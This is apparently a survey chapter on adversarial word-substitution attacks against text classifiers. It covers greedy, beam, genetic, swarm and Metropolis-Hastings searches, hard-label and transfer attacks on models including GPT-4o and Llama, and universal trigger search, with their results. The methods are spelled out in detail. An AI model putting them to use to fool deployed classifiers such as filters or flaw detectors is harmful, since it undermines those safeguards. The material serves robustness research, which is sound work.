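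TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, using 166 queries per review on average. On the much longer IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with an average of 1,134 queries. When Jin and colleagues attacked words in random order while altering the same share of each text, BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%.

PWWS tries to account for the quality of the substitutes before it settles the order. For each word, it finds the WordNet synonym that lowers the probability of the correct class most, and records the drop, ΔP. It also measures the word's saliency, S, which is the drop when an "unknown" token takes the word's place. Words are then replaced in descending order of

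softmax(S) × ΔP

where softmax raises e to the power of each saliency and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. This compresses the differences. A word with a saliency of 0.3 gets a weight only 1.35 times that of a word with a saliency of 0, so in most cases ΔP largely decides the order.

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with ranking by saliency alone, using WordNet for both. On IMDB, PWWS lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% by replacing 3.81% of the words. Saliency alone lowered it to 9.64% but replaced 14.38% of the words. One successful edit replaced "funny" with "laughable" in a positive review, which arguably changes the opinion as well as the classifier's prediction. TextAttack's ready-made version of PWWS combines an untargeted goal, WordNet swaps, greedy search with ranking, and rules against changing stop words or changing a word twice.

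### Beam search, genetic search and particle swarms

Plain greedy search skips the ranking step. In each round it queries every substitute for every unchanged word and keeps the single best edit. For the review above, three edits would take 40 + 35 + 30 = 105 queries after the first query. A beam search of width 8 would repeat the second and third rounds for each of its eight partial results, which could bring the count to 560.

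The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues works on 60 altered versions of the text at once:

1. It creates each version by picking a random word, favouring words with many neighbours, and inserting the substitute that most raises the probability of the target class.
2. If the best version fools the model, the search stops. Otherwise, that version passes unchanged into the next generation.
3. To fill the other 59 places, the algorithm draws pairs of parents, with higher-scoring versions more likely to be drawn. A child takes each word at random from one parent or the other, so "engineered" from one and "fully" from the other can end up in the same text.
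4. Each child receives one more substitution, chosen as in step 1, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 generations.

With four candidates for each substitution, a full run tries about 5,000 texts. The attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews, which were cut to at most 100 words, and it changed 14.7% of the words on average. Applying the substitution step greedily, without a population, succeeded on only 52%. That baseline chose which words to replace at random, so the comparison doesn't show that genetic search beats a greedy search that chooses them well.

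Particle swarm optimisation, which Zang and colleagues adapted to text, also keeps 60 versions for up to 20 rounds. Each version, or particle, begins with one random substitution. The search records the best text each particle has been so far and the best found by the whole swarm. In each round, a particle may copy words from its own best text and then from the swarm's best. Each position has a velocity, a number that sets the chance of copying the word there. Early on, particles move mostly towards their own best texts, which spreads out the search, and later they converge on the swarm's best. Particles also continue to receive random substitutions, but these become rarer as more of a text's words differ from the original, and stop once half do.

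Yoo and colleagues give the growth in queries for a text of W words with up to T substitutes each, a beam width of b, and a population of p over g rounds:

| Search method | Queries grow with |
|---|---|
| Greedy with importance ranking | W × T |
| Plain greedy | W² × T |
| Beam search | b × W² × T |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T |

The two population methods differ by a factor of W because a genetic mutation tests substitutes for one word, while a swarm mutation tests them for every word before drawing one. All five methods stop as soon as they succeed, so actual counts can be much lower than the formulas give.

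### Comparing search methods under equal constraints

To compare the methods fairly, Yoo and colleagues ran them all in the same three search spaces, which drew substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet or WordNet. Every substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered text had to score at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity. The embedding space also required a similarity of 0.9 between the original word and its substitute. No method could change a word twice. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on 1,000 Yelp business reviews, 500 MR sentences and, for BERT only, 1,000 SNLI pairs.

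The table gives the results for BERT with HowNet substitutes. Each cell shows the attack success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search method | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.3%, 279 | 48.8%, 49 | 82.6%, 30 |
| Importance ranking by deletion | 91.9%, 364 | 53.6%, 59 | 84.8%, 47 |
| PWWS ranking | 95.1%, 1,300 | 73.6%, 205 | 86.9%, 116 |
| Plain greedy | 93.2%, 3,668 | 78.6%, 214 | 87.3%, 77 |
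| Beam search (b = 8) | 95.6%, 19,810 | 81.2%, 632 | 89.4%, 125 |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.3%, 11,015 | 80.0%, 1,670 | 89.0%, 477 |
| Particle swarm | 96.6%, 62,346 | 82.4%, 2,039 | 89.1%, 398 |

On the long Yelp reviews, ranking by deletion is hard to beat for the number of queries it uses. Beam search gained 3.7 percentage points over it but used 54 times as many queries, and particle swarm gained 4.7 points with 171 times as many. On MR sentences, ranking fell almost 28 points behind beam search, which needed only 632 queries. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and importance ranking for anything longer than a few sentences. If the number of queries doesn't matter, they recommend beam search or particle swarm.

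Two of the published methods did less well. Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, the genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one. PWWS used more queries than plain greedy search in eight, and its success rate was 2.5 percentage points lower on average. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the problem may be approximately submodular for models like BERT, meaning that an edit adds less when other edits have already been made. Greedy methods tend to do well on such problems because an early choice rarely rules out a much better combination.

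Gradients helped little in choosing which words to attack. In 12 of the 15 combinations, ranking words by the effect of deleting them or replacing them with an "unknown" token did at least as well as ranking them by gradient size. An attacker who sees only probabilities therefore loses little at this stage, although the ranking requires one query per word.

Yoo and colleagues found that the order in which the search tries words matters less than Jin and colleagues' experiment suggests. With WordNet substitutes on Yelp, the attack succeeded on 53.9% of reviews when it tried words in random order and 54.3% when it ranked them by deletion. The results probably differ because Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words altered, whereas Yoo and colleagues let the search continue through the whole text. A random search eventually reaches the important words, but it changes more words on the way.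 On Yelp it changed 11.2% of words, compared with 9.4% for ranking by deletion.

Beam search changed the fewest words. On Yelp reviews that every method successfully attacked with HowNet substitutes, it altered 2.4% of the words, compared with 5.1% for ranking by deletion and 6.1% for particle swarm. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, rose by 21%, 46% and 62% respectively. Someone who wants a few inconspicuous examples may therefore prefer beam search even on long texts.

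The best method also depends on the query budget. On Yelp and MR, importance ranking did best when the budget was small, but plain greedy and beam search overtook it as the budget grew. On SNLI, where the attacker can change only a short hypothesis, ranking wasn't worth the queries it used. The averages in the table understate the number of queries a whole test needs because they leave out failed attacks, which usually use the most. In one of Belde and colleagues' experiments on IMDB, successful attacks averaged 363 queries and failed attacks averaged 865.

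The search space made more difference than the search method. The same beam search against BERT on Yelp succeeded on 42.7% of reviews with substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, 67.3% with substitutes from WordNet and 95.6% with substitutes from HowNet.

A similar effect explains TextFooler's apparent advantage over the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. Jin and colleagues reported success rates on SNLI of 95.8% for TextFooler and 70.0% for the genetic attack, but the two attacks used different constraints. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran both search methods under the same constraints against BERT on 1,000 MR sentences.

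| Constraints | TextFooler's greedy search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 91.1%, 77 queries | 95.0%, 3,226 queries |
| Stricter, set to match human judgements of meaning | 10.6%, 27 queries | 12.0%, 4,432 queries |

Genetic search was the more successful of the two, but it took over 40 times as much computation. In the benchmark, it also beat ranking by deletion on MR, but it did not beat beam search. Changing the search method moved the success rate by at most four points, while tightening the constraints lowered it by more than 80.

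### Attacks with only a label or a few queries

When the model returns only a label, an attacker can start with a text that already fools it and work back towards the original, as in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020). The attack replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores original words one at a time, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original in meaning, and stops before the correct label returns. A genetic algorithm then improves the result.

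When probabilities are available, the obvious place to reduce queries is the ranking of words, which takes 215 queries for an IMDB review of average length before the attack replaces anything. An earlier method, BinarySelect, deletes each half of the text in turn, continues with the half whose removal lowers the probability more, and repeats until one word is left. This takes about 16 queries for 215 words, but it can miss an important word in the half it discards. Belde and colleagues combine the two approaches. For long texts, their version that uses the fewest queries deletes whole sentences to find the most influential one, splits it further if it is long, and then tests the remaining words individually.

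The combined method saves a moderate number of queries when there is no limit on how many words the attack may change. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on IMDB, it needed 362 queries per success, compared with 425 for word-by-word ranking and 484 for BinarySelect. All three methods had success rates of 98% or 99%. Belde and colleagues highlight the reduction of about a quarter relative to BinarySelect, but the reduction relative to word-by-word ranking is 15%.

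When the attack could change only three words, the combined method needed 34 queries per success instead of 215, but it succeeded on 13% of the reviews instead of 18%. With a limit of 15 words, it succeeded on 41% instead of 56%. A ranking that uses fewer queries finds the important words less reliably, and an attack with no word limit can compensate by changing more of the text.

The same study also tests Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024. Word-by-word ranking succeeded on 98% of the IMDB reviews that the model had classified correctly, using 430 queries. The best of the new methods reached the same rate with 415 queries, only 15 fewer. On AG News, the success rate was 67%, but the attack changed 28% of the words on average. The replacement step accepted any WordNet synonym without checking whether the sentence kept its meaning, and Belde and colleagues did not have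 people review the results. These rates therefore can't be compared with those from stricter search spaces.

An attacker can avoid most queries to the victim by searching on other models. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses four surrogates, which are classifiers that the attacker controls and that do the same task as the victim. The attack combines their probabilities using several sets of weights, so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one surrogate. For each set, it replaces more words than its limit allows and then undoes the replacements that contribute least. This produces 40 candidates. The attack favours those that still mislead the surrogates after a few further synonym swaps, on the theory that they are less tied to the details of one model. It sends the best ten to the victim and succeeds if any of them misleads it.

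SEP-Attack, using LSTM, TextCNN and two relatives of BERT as surrogates, succeeded against BERT on 70.2% of MR sentences, 58.8% of AG News items and 99.1% of IMDB reviews. TextFooler, limited to 100 queries, succeeded on 47.1%, 18.8% and 7.1%. On IMDB, TextFooler uses up its queries before it has finished ranking the words of an average review. The comparison is therefore realistic for a service that restricts queries, but it gives little evidence of how the two searches would compare without a limit. Most of SEP-Attack's advantage seems to come from its replace-and-restore search. On AG News, dropping the final selection of candidates lowered the success rate by only 0.4 points, and using random weights lowered it by 1.5.

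The attack also transferred to commercial services and larger models. On a sample of 100 Yelp reviews, it succeeded 75.3% of the time against Google Cloud's sentiment classifier and 64.1% of the time against Alibaba Cloud's. Liu and colleagues then compared how SEP-Attack and two earlier transfer attacks performed against three language models used as classifiers.

| Victim model | SEP-Attack, AG News | SEP-Attack, Yelp | Better of the two earlier attacks, Yelp |
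|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.7% | 65.0% | 12.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 41.6% | 72.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% | 16.3% |

These three models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the rates may not carry over to current systems. But none of the surrogates was a large language model, so the rates do show that a large general-purpose model can share weaknesses with much smaller classifiers.

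## Sampling word substitutions with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm

Greedy, beam and population searches choose substitutes by how far they push the classifier towards a wrong answer, and rely on constraints to keep the text readable. Zhang and colleagues' Metropolis-Hastings attack (MHA) builds fluency into the search itself. It gives every possible text a weight that is high only if the text is both fluent and misclassified, then moves randomly from text to text, favouring those with high weights.

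### How Metropolis-Hastings sampling works

The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm draws random items from a collection that is too large to list. Metropolis and four co-authors published the first version in 1953, for calculations in physics, and Hastings generalised it in 1970. The user supplies a target distribution and a proposal. The target distribution, π, gives each item a weight, and the algorithm should draw items in proportion to their weights. The proposal, g, is a random procedure that suggests a new item x′ when the current one is x.

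The algorithm starts anywhere, gets a suggestion from the proposal, and either moves to it or stays put. It moves with probability

min{1, [π(x′) · g(x | x′)] / [π(x) · g(x′ | x)]}

where g(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x and g(x | x′) is the chance of proposing the way back. The sequence of items that results is called a Markov chain.

Suppose there are only two sentences, A with weight 1 and B with weight 3, and the proposal is always to switch to the other sentence. The two g terms are equal, so they cancel. The chain always accepts a move from A to B, and accepts a move from B to A with probability 1/3. In the long run it spends a quarter of its time at A and three quarters at B. At those proportions, a quarter of all steps go from A to B and a quarter go back (three quarters times a third), so the proportions stay the same.

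The g terms correct for an asymmetric proposal. Without them, the chain would visit some items too often simply because the proposal generates them more frequently. The g terms also rule out moves that the proposal cannot reverse, which matters for MHA. If the proposal can never lead from x′ back to x, then g(x | x′) is 0 and the chain never moves from x to x′, however high the weight of x′.

The formula is convenient for text because it uses only the ratio of two weights, so we don't have to add up the weights of all possible sentences. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and only if the chain can get from any text to any other. Early samples depend on where the chain started.

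### From writing sentences to attacking classifiers

MHA adapts *CGMH*, a sentence-generation method that three of MHA's four authors had also worked on. In *CGMH*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) used Metropolis-Hastings sampling to write sentences containing given keywords, correct errors and paraphrase. Their program picks a random word and, with equal probability, replaces it, deletes it or inserts a new word there. In one run, six such edits turned "what movie do you like most" into "which movie do you think is the best".

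A chain that edits one word at a time can only get from "Paris is located in France" to "Is Paris located in France?" by passing through a sentence that isn't English, which the algorithm will nearly always reject. *Language Generation via Combinatorial Constraint Satisfaction* (2020) gives this example and avoids the problem by searching several edits ahead and proposing them as a single move.

The CGMH target for paraphrases multiplies two numbers, the probability that a language model gives the sentence and a score for how well it matches the original's meaning. MHA keeps the first and replaces the second:

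π(x) ∝ LM(x) · C(ỹ | x)

LM(x) is the language model's probability for the text x, and C(ỹ | x) is the probability that the victim model gives to a wrong label ỹ. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Garbled text has a low LM(x), and text that the victim model classifies correctly has a low C(ỹ | x). The formula no longer includes the original text.

MHA works through the words from left to right and then starts again. To replace a word, it first picks 30 candidates using two language models, one scoring how well each candidate follows the text before it and the other how well it precedes the text after it. MHA then runs the classifier on the text with each candidate in place and draws one candidate with a probability proportional to π. To insert a word, it adds a random word and then replaces that word in the same way. A deletion just removes the word. Without the preselection, MHA would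 have to run the classifier on every word in the vocabulary. Even with it, 200 proposals with 30 candidates each take 6,000 queries, the limit that Zhang and colleagues set.

The white-box version uses the gradient to choose the 30 candidates. It multiplies each word's language-model score by the cosine similarity between two vectors: the gradient of the loss on the wrong label, and the current word's embedding minus the candidate's. The product is large for fluent words that lie in the direction where the wrong label becomes more probable. Unlike HotFlip's estimate, it ignores the distance between the two words' embeddings. This version only makes replacements, because there is no simple gradient for adding or removing a word.

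### One replacement, worked through

This example uses the sentence "a man has a device near his mouth" and, for simplicity, three candidates for the last word instead of 30. The weights are invented.

| Candidate | Weight π | Chance of being proposed |
|---|---|---|
| mouth | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| face | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| car | 0.075 | 0.75 |

If MHA proposes "car", the ratio of the weights is 0.075 / 0.010 = 7.5. The chance of proposing "mouth" from "car" is 0.10, and the chance of proposing "car" from "mouth" is 0.75, so the ratio of the g terms is 0.10 / 0.75, or about 0.133. The two ratios multiply to 1, so MHA accepts the move. For "face" the ratios are 1.5 and about 0.667, which also multiply to 1. MHA accepts both moves because it already proposes words in proportion to their weights.

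Now suppose that the current word is "lips", which isn't on the list. The black-box version chooses its candidates from the surrounding words alone, so the list would be the same after a move to "car" and still wouldn't include "lips". The chance of going back is 0, and so is the acceptance probability. Under the published formulas, then, the acceptance test for a black-box replacement always succeeds if the current word is among the candidates and always fails if it isn't, in which case the attack has wasted its queries.

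The reported acceptance rates are consistent with this. Miao and colleagues treat replacements as always accepted and report acceptance rates of 100% for replacement, 8% to 11% for insertion and 3% to 5% for deletion, with an overall rate of about 33%. Black-box MHA accepted only 17.9% of its proposals on IMDB and 9.7% on SNLI. If it had used the three operations equally often, as CGMH does, and accepted every replacement, its rate would have been at least 33%. The current word was probably often missing from the list, although MHA may also have tried fewer replacements.

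White-box MHA accepted 34.4% of moves on IMDB and 13.3% on SNLI, which is harder to explain. Its list depends on the current word, so the all-or-nothing rule isn't exact. But if a move follows the gradient, the reverse move goes against it, so the old word would tend to get a negative score and drop off the list. Taken literally, the formulas should reject most of these moves. Either the gradient often changed direction between the two texts, or the program computed the reverse move differently.

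A later sampler uses gradients without this problem. In *Oops I Took A Gradient*, Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021) estimate the effect of every single-position change with HotFlip's first-order formula, applied to the logarithm of the target weight. They propose each change with probability proportional to e^(d/2), where d is its estimated effect. A change estimated to raise the logarithm by 2 is about 2.7 times as likely to be proposed as one estimated to leave it unchanged, and every change remains possible. The program then measures the proposed change's true effect, computes a new gradient to find the probability of proposing the reverse change, and applies the standard acceptance test.

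Errors in the estimate therefore slow the sampler down but don't bias it. The method halves d because favoring improvements more strongly would make the reverse move too improbable. Grathwohl and colleagues tested the method on statistical models such as grids of interacting magnets, not on attacks. It could sample from MHA's existing target if the language model and the classifier use the same tokens.

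### Why the output is not a sample from the target

MHA returns the first text that changes the label. The Metropolis-Hastings guarantee is about where the chain spends its time in the long run, so it doesn't cover the first label-changing text the chain reaches. That text depends on the starting point and on the order in which MHA visits the words. If changing either the third word or the twelfth would fool the classifier, the attack may return the change to the third even if the other reads far better. With 200 proposals, it wouldn't get through an average IMDB review once. Zhang and colleagues also note that stopping as soon as the label changes can leave a sentence incomplete.

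A true sample from the target distribution π would be useless, because π doesn't depend on the original text and a chain that ran long enough would produce text unrelated to it. If the original were a positive review, the chain would end up with some fluent text that the classifier rates negative, most likely a short one, because each extra word lowers the language model's probability. Many such texts would be genuinely negative reviews. Stopping early keeps the output close to the original, so MHA is better understood as a randomised search that uses π to choose each step.

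An attacker does not need to sample faithfully from the target distribution. *R&R* (2021) describes another attack that rewrites sentences, and its appendix compares the procedure with Metropolis-Hastings. The procedure leaves out one term of the acceptance rule, which biases the chain towards high-scoring sentences and makes the attack more effective.

### Results against the genetic attack

Zhang and colleagues compared MHA with the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. The attacks targeted an LSTM with 83.1% accuracy on IMDB and a model called BiDAF with 81.1% accuracy on SNLI. The test used 1,000 reviews and 500 sentence pairs that the models had classified correctly. On IMDB, MHA was not allowed to change sentiment words such as "great" or negations such as "not". Perplexity was measured with GPT-2, an earlier language model from OpenAI.

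| Dataset and attack | Success rate | Queries | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, genetic | 98.7% | 1,428 | 421 |
| IMDB, black-box MHA | 98.7% | 1,372 | 386 |
| IMDB, white-box MHA | 99.9% | 748 | 375 |
| SNLI, genetic | 76.8% | 972 | 834 |
| SNLI, black-box MHA | 86.6% | 682 | 359 |
| SNLI, white-box MHA | 88.6% | 525 | 332 |

On IMDB, the black-box version had the same success rate as the genetic attack and used 4% fewer queries. Its advantage was clear on SNLI, where it had no list of forbidden words. The gradient helped most on IMDB, where it nearly halved the number of queries.

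Human rankings of fluency only partly matched GPT-2's perplexity scores. Three volunteers ranked the three attacks' versions of 20 SNLI examples, with 1 as the most fluent. Black-box MHA had the best average rank, 1.80, followed by the genetic attack at 1.93 and white-box MHA at 2.03, although white-box MHA had the lowest perplexity. These differences are small for a sample of 20 examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using the gradient to choose candidates may make the sentences less natural.

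They also retrained the IMDB classifier from scratch with adversarial examples in the training data, and attacked it again.

| Examples added in training | Genetic attack | Black-box MHA | White-box MHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Genetic | 93.8% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Black-box MHA | 93.0% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| White-box MHA | 92.4% | 97.5% | 100.0% |

Training on MHA's examples protected the model against the genetic attack slightly better than training on the genetic attack's own examples. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their view that fluent examples make better training data. But the protection was slight in every case. White-box MHA still succeeded at least 99.7% of the time against the retrained classifiers, so an attacker who could read their weights could fool them about as easily as before.

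Adding 250 white-box examples to 10,000 SNLI training pairs raised accuracy on clean text from 58.9% to 60.0%, while accuracy with genetic examples was 58.8%. With 100,000 pairs, the white-box examples raised accuracy from 73.0% to 73.5%, and the genetic examples did just as well.

### Whether the altered sentences still have the same answer

In one published SNLI example, the premise is "a man is holding a microphone in front of his mouth" and the hypothesis is "a male has a device near his mouth". The model correctly answered that the premise entails the hypothesis. Black-box MHA changed the hypothesis to "a man has a device near his car", and the model changed its answer to "neutral". The new answer is correct because the premise doesn't mention a car. White-box MHA replaced "mouth" with "home", with the same result. The genetic attack produced "a masculine has a device near his mouth",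 which is bad English, but the model's answer to it was wrong.

A second example is doubtful too. The premise describes three men on a beach with refuse carts in front of them. MHA changed the hypothesis from "empty trash cans are sitting on a beach" to "the trash cans are sitting on a beach". The model's prediction then changed from contradiction to entailment, which is arguably the correct label for the new sentence.

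Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MHA may substitute irrelevant words and change the meaning, and they propose limiting the distance between embeddings as a remedy. Their check missed this problem because they ran it on IMDB rather than SNLI. Three volunteers labelled 40 altered IMDB reviews per attack, and agreed with the original label 98.3% of the time for the genetic attack, 99.2% for black-box MHA and 96.7% for white-box MHA. These rates differ by at most three judgements out of 120. The reviews were also long, and the attacks could not change their sentiment words, so the results are weak evidence about SNLI's short hypotheses, in which any noun could change. MHA seemed to do best on SNLI, but the success rates there must include some cases in which the model was right about the altered text.

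Yoo and colleagues made the same criticism. The genetic attack has constraints intended to preserve meaning and MHA does not, so the two attacks did not share a search space. Yoo and colleagues left MHA out of their benchmark because they could not replicate its results.

Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, later ran MHA as a baseline, with up to 1,000 iterations. It succeeded more often than the genetic attack in all eight combinations of four datasets and two victim models. On IMDB it succeeded 79.9% of the time against a classifier based on BERT and 91% against a smaller network. Both rates were lower than Zhang and colleagues had found with a different victim. The results gave less support to the claim about fluency, as MHA's texts had higher perplexity than the genetic attack's in five of the eight combinations. MHA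 was also slow, taking 414 seconds per text against the BERT-based model on a dataset of short messages labelled by emotion, compared with 162 for a faster version of the genetic attack and less than one for PWWS.

This kind of sampling suits program code better. A classifier might judge whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. Renaming a variable throughout the program doesn't change what the program does, so an attack that only renames variables can't turn a wrong answer into a right one the way "car" did. The new names may still make the code harder for a person to read, and the argument fails if the model's task is to judge the names themselves.

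### Putting the meaning back into the target

Later samplers restored the link to the original text. Fraud's Bargain Attack, which Ni, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, introduced, uses a target proportional to

R + λ · Sem(x′, x)

Sem is the similarity between the sentence vectors of the altered and original texts, and λ sets how much it counts. R is 1 minus the probability of the correct class, but it stops rising once that probability falls to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. After that, only greater similarity can raise the weight. The proposal tends to pick the words whose deletion changes the classifier's output most, and draws replacements partly from a masked language model and partly from words with neighbouring embeddings. The attack also runs for a fixed number of steps instead of stopping at the first success, and returns the successful text with the fewest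 changes.

In the same study, random edits without the acceptance test fooled a BERT-based classifier on 21.4% of AG News items. Adding the test raised this to 81.9% and reduced the share of words changed from 17.2% to 11.0%.

Reversible Jump Attack, from the 2024 study, changes how the search sets the number of altered words. Each step either alters one more word or restores one, and it tends to restore when the altered words are the influential ones. The name comes from a form of Metropolis-Hastings for problems where the number of unknowns can vary. New words must be among both a masked language model's top 30 suggestions and HowNet's synonyms. The target is the probability of a wrong answer multiplied by similarity, so a text has to score reasonably well on both.

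A second procedure, Modification Reduction, then tries to undo changes. It restores some original words, preferring those with little influence, draws new substitutes for the rest, and tests each step with the acceptance rule. In an example from the emotion dataset, the combined attack needed only to change "made a wonderful new friend" to "made a lovely new friend" to cut the model's confidence in the right emotion to 0.8%.

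These targets are quite flat. In Reversible Jump Attack, a successful text with a similarity of 0.6 has two thirds of the weight of an equally successful one with a similarity of 0.9. Heavily altered texts vastly outnumber lightly altered ones, so a faithful sample would probably be heavily altered. As with MHA, the useful output therefore comes from departing from pure sampling, in this case by picking the best text the chain has visited.

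### Sampling without a chain

Ni, Gong and Liu (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation*, dispense with the chain and draw whole texts at once. Their attack gives each word a list of substitutes, all equally probable at first, and repeats three steps for up to 50 rounds:

1. It draws 100 altered texts, choosing the substitute for each word independently.
2. It scores each text by its effect on the victim multiplied by its similarity to the original, and keeps the best half.
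3. It sets each substitute's new probability to its share of the best half. A substitute that appears in 30 of the 50 best texts gets a probability of 0.6.

At the end, the attack takes the most probable substitute for each word. A full run can use 5,000 queries. Because the method draws each word independently, it can represent two substitutes that work only as a pair only by settling on both.

The same group tested all of these attacks on BERT-based classifiers with the same clean accuracy, so the results are roughly comparable. Each cell gives the success rate and the share of words changed. SST here is the version with only positive and negative labels.

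| Attack | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| MHA | 84.5%, 17.2% | 79.9%, 6.9% |
| Fraud's Bargain Attack | 99.3%, 10.1% | 100%, 5.9% |
| Reversible Jump Attack | 96.4%, 15.3% | 92.1%, 5.9% |
| Reversible Jump with Modification Reduction | 98.7%, 11.2% | 100%, 4.3% |
| Cross-entropy attack | 96.5%, 10.1% | 100%, 5.6% |

All the later attacks beat MHA, but they don't steadily improve on one another. The 2025 study reports that the cross-entropy attack beats Reversible Jump Attack, which is true of the version without Modification Reduction. The full version from 2024 did slightly better than the cross-entropy attack on SST and changed fewer words on IMDB.

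Comparisons on AG News are less trustworthy. Particle swarm optimisation, a baseline in all three studies, succeeded against the BERT-based classifier 67.8% of the time in the 2023 study and 93.4% in the other two. At the higher rate, it would have beaten Fraud's Bargain Attack on this dataset.

The cross-entropy attack also works on translation systems, where the goal is to lower the BLEU score. In one example, it changed "General Edward Hand" to "Admiral Edward Hand", and the score fell by 19 points. But the correct translation also changed, so even a perfect translation of the new sentence would lose points against the old reference.

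When the victim returns only a label, every text that fails to fool it scores 0. If more than half of the texts fail, the cut-off for the "best half" can drop to 0, and all 100 texts then count equally towards the new probabilities. This may be one reason why the success rate on AG News fell from 98.0% when the victim returned probabilities to 36.9% when it returned only labels. This was still slightly better than three rival attacks designed for labels, the best of which reached 36.1%. Against two small open language models used as classifiers, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), the attack succeeded on 37.8% and 36.5% of items, about three percentage points more than the better of two rivals.

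### Sampling when queries are scarce

In most of these attacks, the sampler has to query the victim before it can decide whether to accept a text. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes this decision before querying. It is designed for victims that return only a label and limit the number of queries. Like earlier hard-label attacks, it starts from a randomly altered text that already fools the victim, and restores some of the original words. Then it repeatedly proposes a random synonym at one of the positions that still differ from the original.

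The target for the acceptance test has two factors, and neither requires a new query. The first favours positions that were often altered in texts that fooled the model earlier in the same attack. The second combines similarity, the share of words restored, grammar and perplexity. LBA sends a text to the model only if it passes the test, and each success updates the counts of altered positions. In an experiment on film reviews from MR, 28.8% of the accepted texts fooled the model, compared with 21.8% when LBA ignored the counts.

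LBA isn't strict Metropolis-Hastings sampling, because its target changes as it learns and its acceptance formula uses a similarity measure instead of the actual proposal probabilities. In practice, the acceptance test filters proposals to save queries.

Guo and colleagues started LBA and four other hard-label attacks with the same random procedure, so all five had the same success rate and differed only in the quality of their texts. With 50 queries per MR sentence, the attacks succeeded against BERT 90.7% of the time. LBA changed 14.0% of the words, while the best of the other attacks changed 21.6%. The gap was wider on IMDB, where the attacks succeeded 87.3% of the time with 400 queries. LBA changed 4.2% of the words there, and the best of the others changed 14.1%.

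The attacks also worked on larger models. With the same 50 queries, they succeeded on 71.7% of MR sentences against a GPT-4o model. LBA changed 19.8% of the words, compared with 31.8% for the best competing method. On Yelp reviews, with 200 queries, the success rate was 50.7%.

Not all of these successes are adversarial examples. Ten volunteers labelled 50 of LBA's altered texts from each of two datasets, IMDB and MR, all made to fool BERT. They agreed with the original label for 90.6% of the IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of the MR sentences. The four competing methods scored between 62.8% and 67.5% on MR. GPT-4o gave the original label to 66.2% of LBA's altered MR sentences, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones. A one-sentence review has so few words that replacing three of them can change or obscure the opinion, even when the target includes an automatic similarity score.

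## Finding a trigger that works on every input

LBA and competing methods use 50 to 400 queries per text. With a universal trigger, the attacker does one long search in advance and can then attack new texts without querying the model. Wallace and colleagues find such triggers by extending HotFlip from a single text to a whole dataset.

### The objective and the search

The search looks for the trigger t_adv that minimises

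E_{t∼T} [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

Here f is the victim model, (t_adv; t) is the text t with the trigger attached, ỹ is the answer the attacker wants, and L is the loss on that answer. E_{t∼T} is the average over texts from a dataset T. If the attacker wants a classifier to rate positive reviews as negative, T would contain positive reviews and ỹ would be "negative".

The search starts with a trigger of the chosen length made of a neutral word, such as "the the the", and repeats four steps:

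1. It puts the trigger in front of every review in a batch and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each trigger word's embedding, averaged over the batch.
2. For each position in the trigger, it scores every word in the vocabulary with HotFlip's formula, (e_b − e_a) · g, where g is now the average gradient. It keeps the k words with the lowest scores.
3. Working from left to right, it tries each of the k words in its position, runs the model on the batch to get the true loss, and keeps the best b triggers.
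4. It takes a new batch and starts again from the best trigger, until the trigger stops improving.

Scoring a word with the average gradient gives the same result as scoring it on each review separately and averaging the scores, so one average gradient is enough. Suppose one word has estimated effects of −3, 0 and 0 on the losses of three reviews, and another has −1.2 on each. The averages are −1 and −1.2, so the second word ranks higher, although HotFlip would choose the first if it were attacking only the first review.

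A low average loss doesn't always mean that many labels have changed. Lowering one review's loss from 5 to 3 reduces the average more than lowering another's from 0.8 to 0.6, but with two classes only the second change flips the label.

### Choosing the settings

Longer triggers are usually more effective but easier to notice. Wallace and colleagues reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 46% with one word, 29.1% with three and 13% with ten. But extra words don't always help. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) ran the same method on their own classifier in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, and accuracy was 10.7% with a five-word trigger and 15.5% with an eight-word trigger.

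Testing the top 20 candidates (k = 20) worked much better than taking the word with the best estimate, for the same reason that rescoring helped HotFlip. With 20 candidates and a beam width of 1, a three-word trigger requires 60 tests on the batch in each round. A wider beam made little difference for classifiers but helped substantially with reading comprehension, so Wallace and colleagues used a width of 5 there. Searches from different random starting words ended with similar losses, which suggests that a model has many effective triggers.

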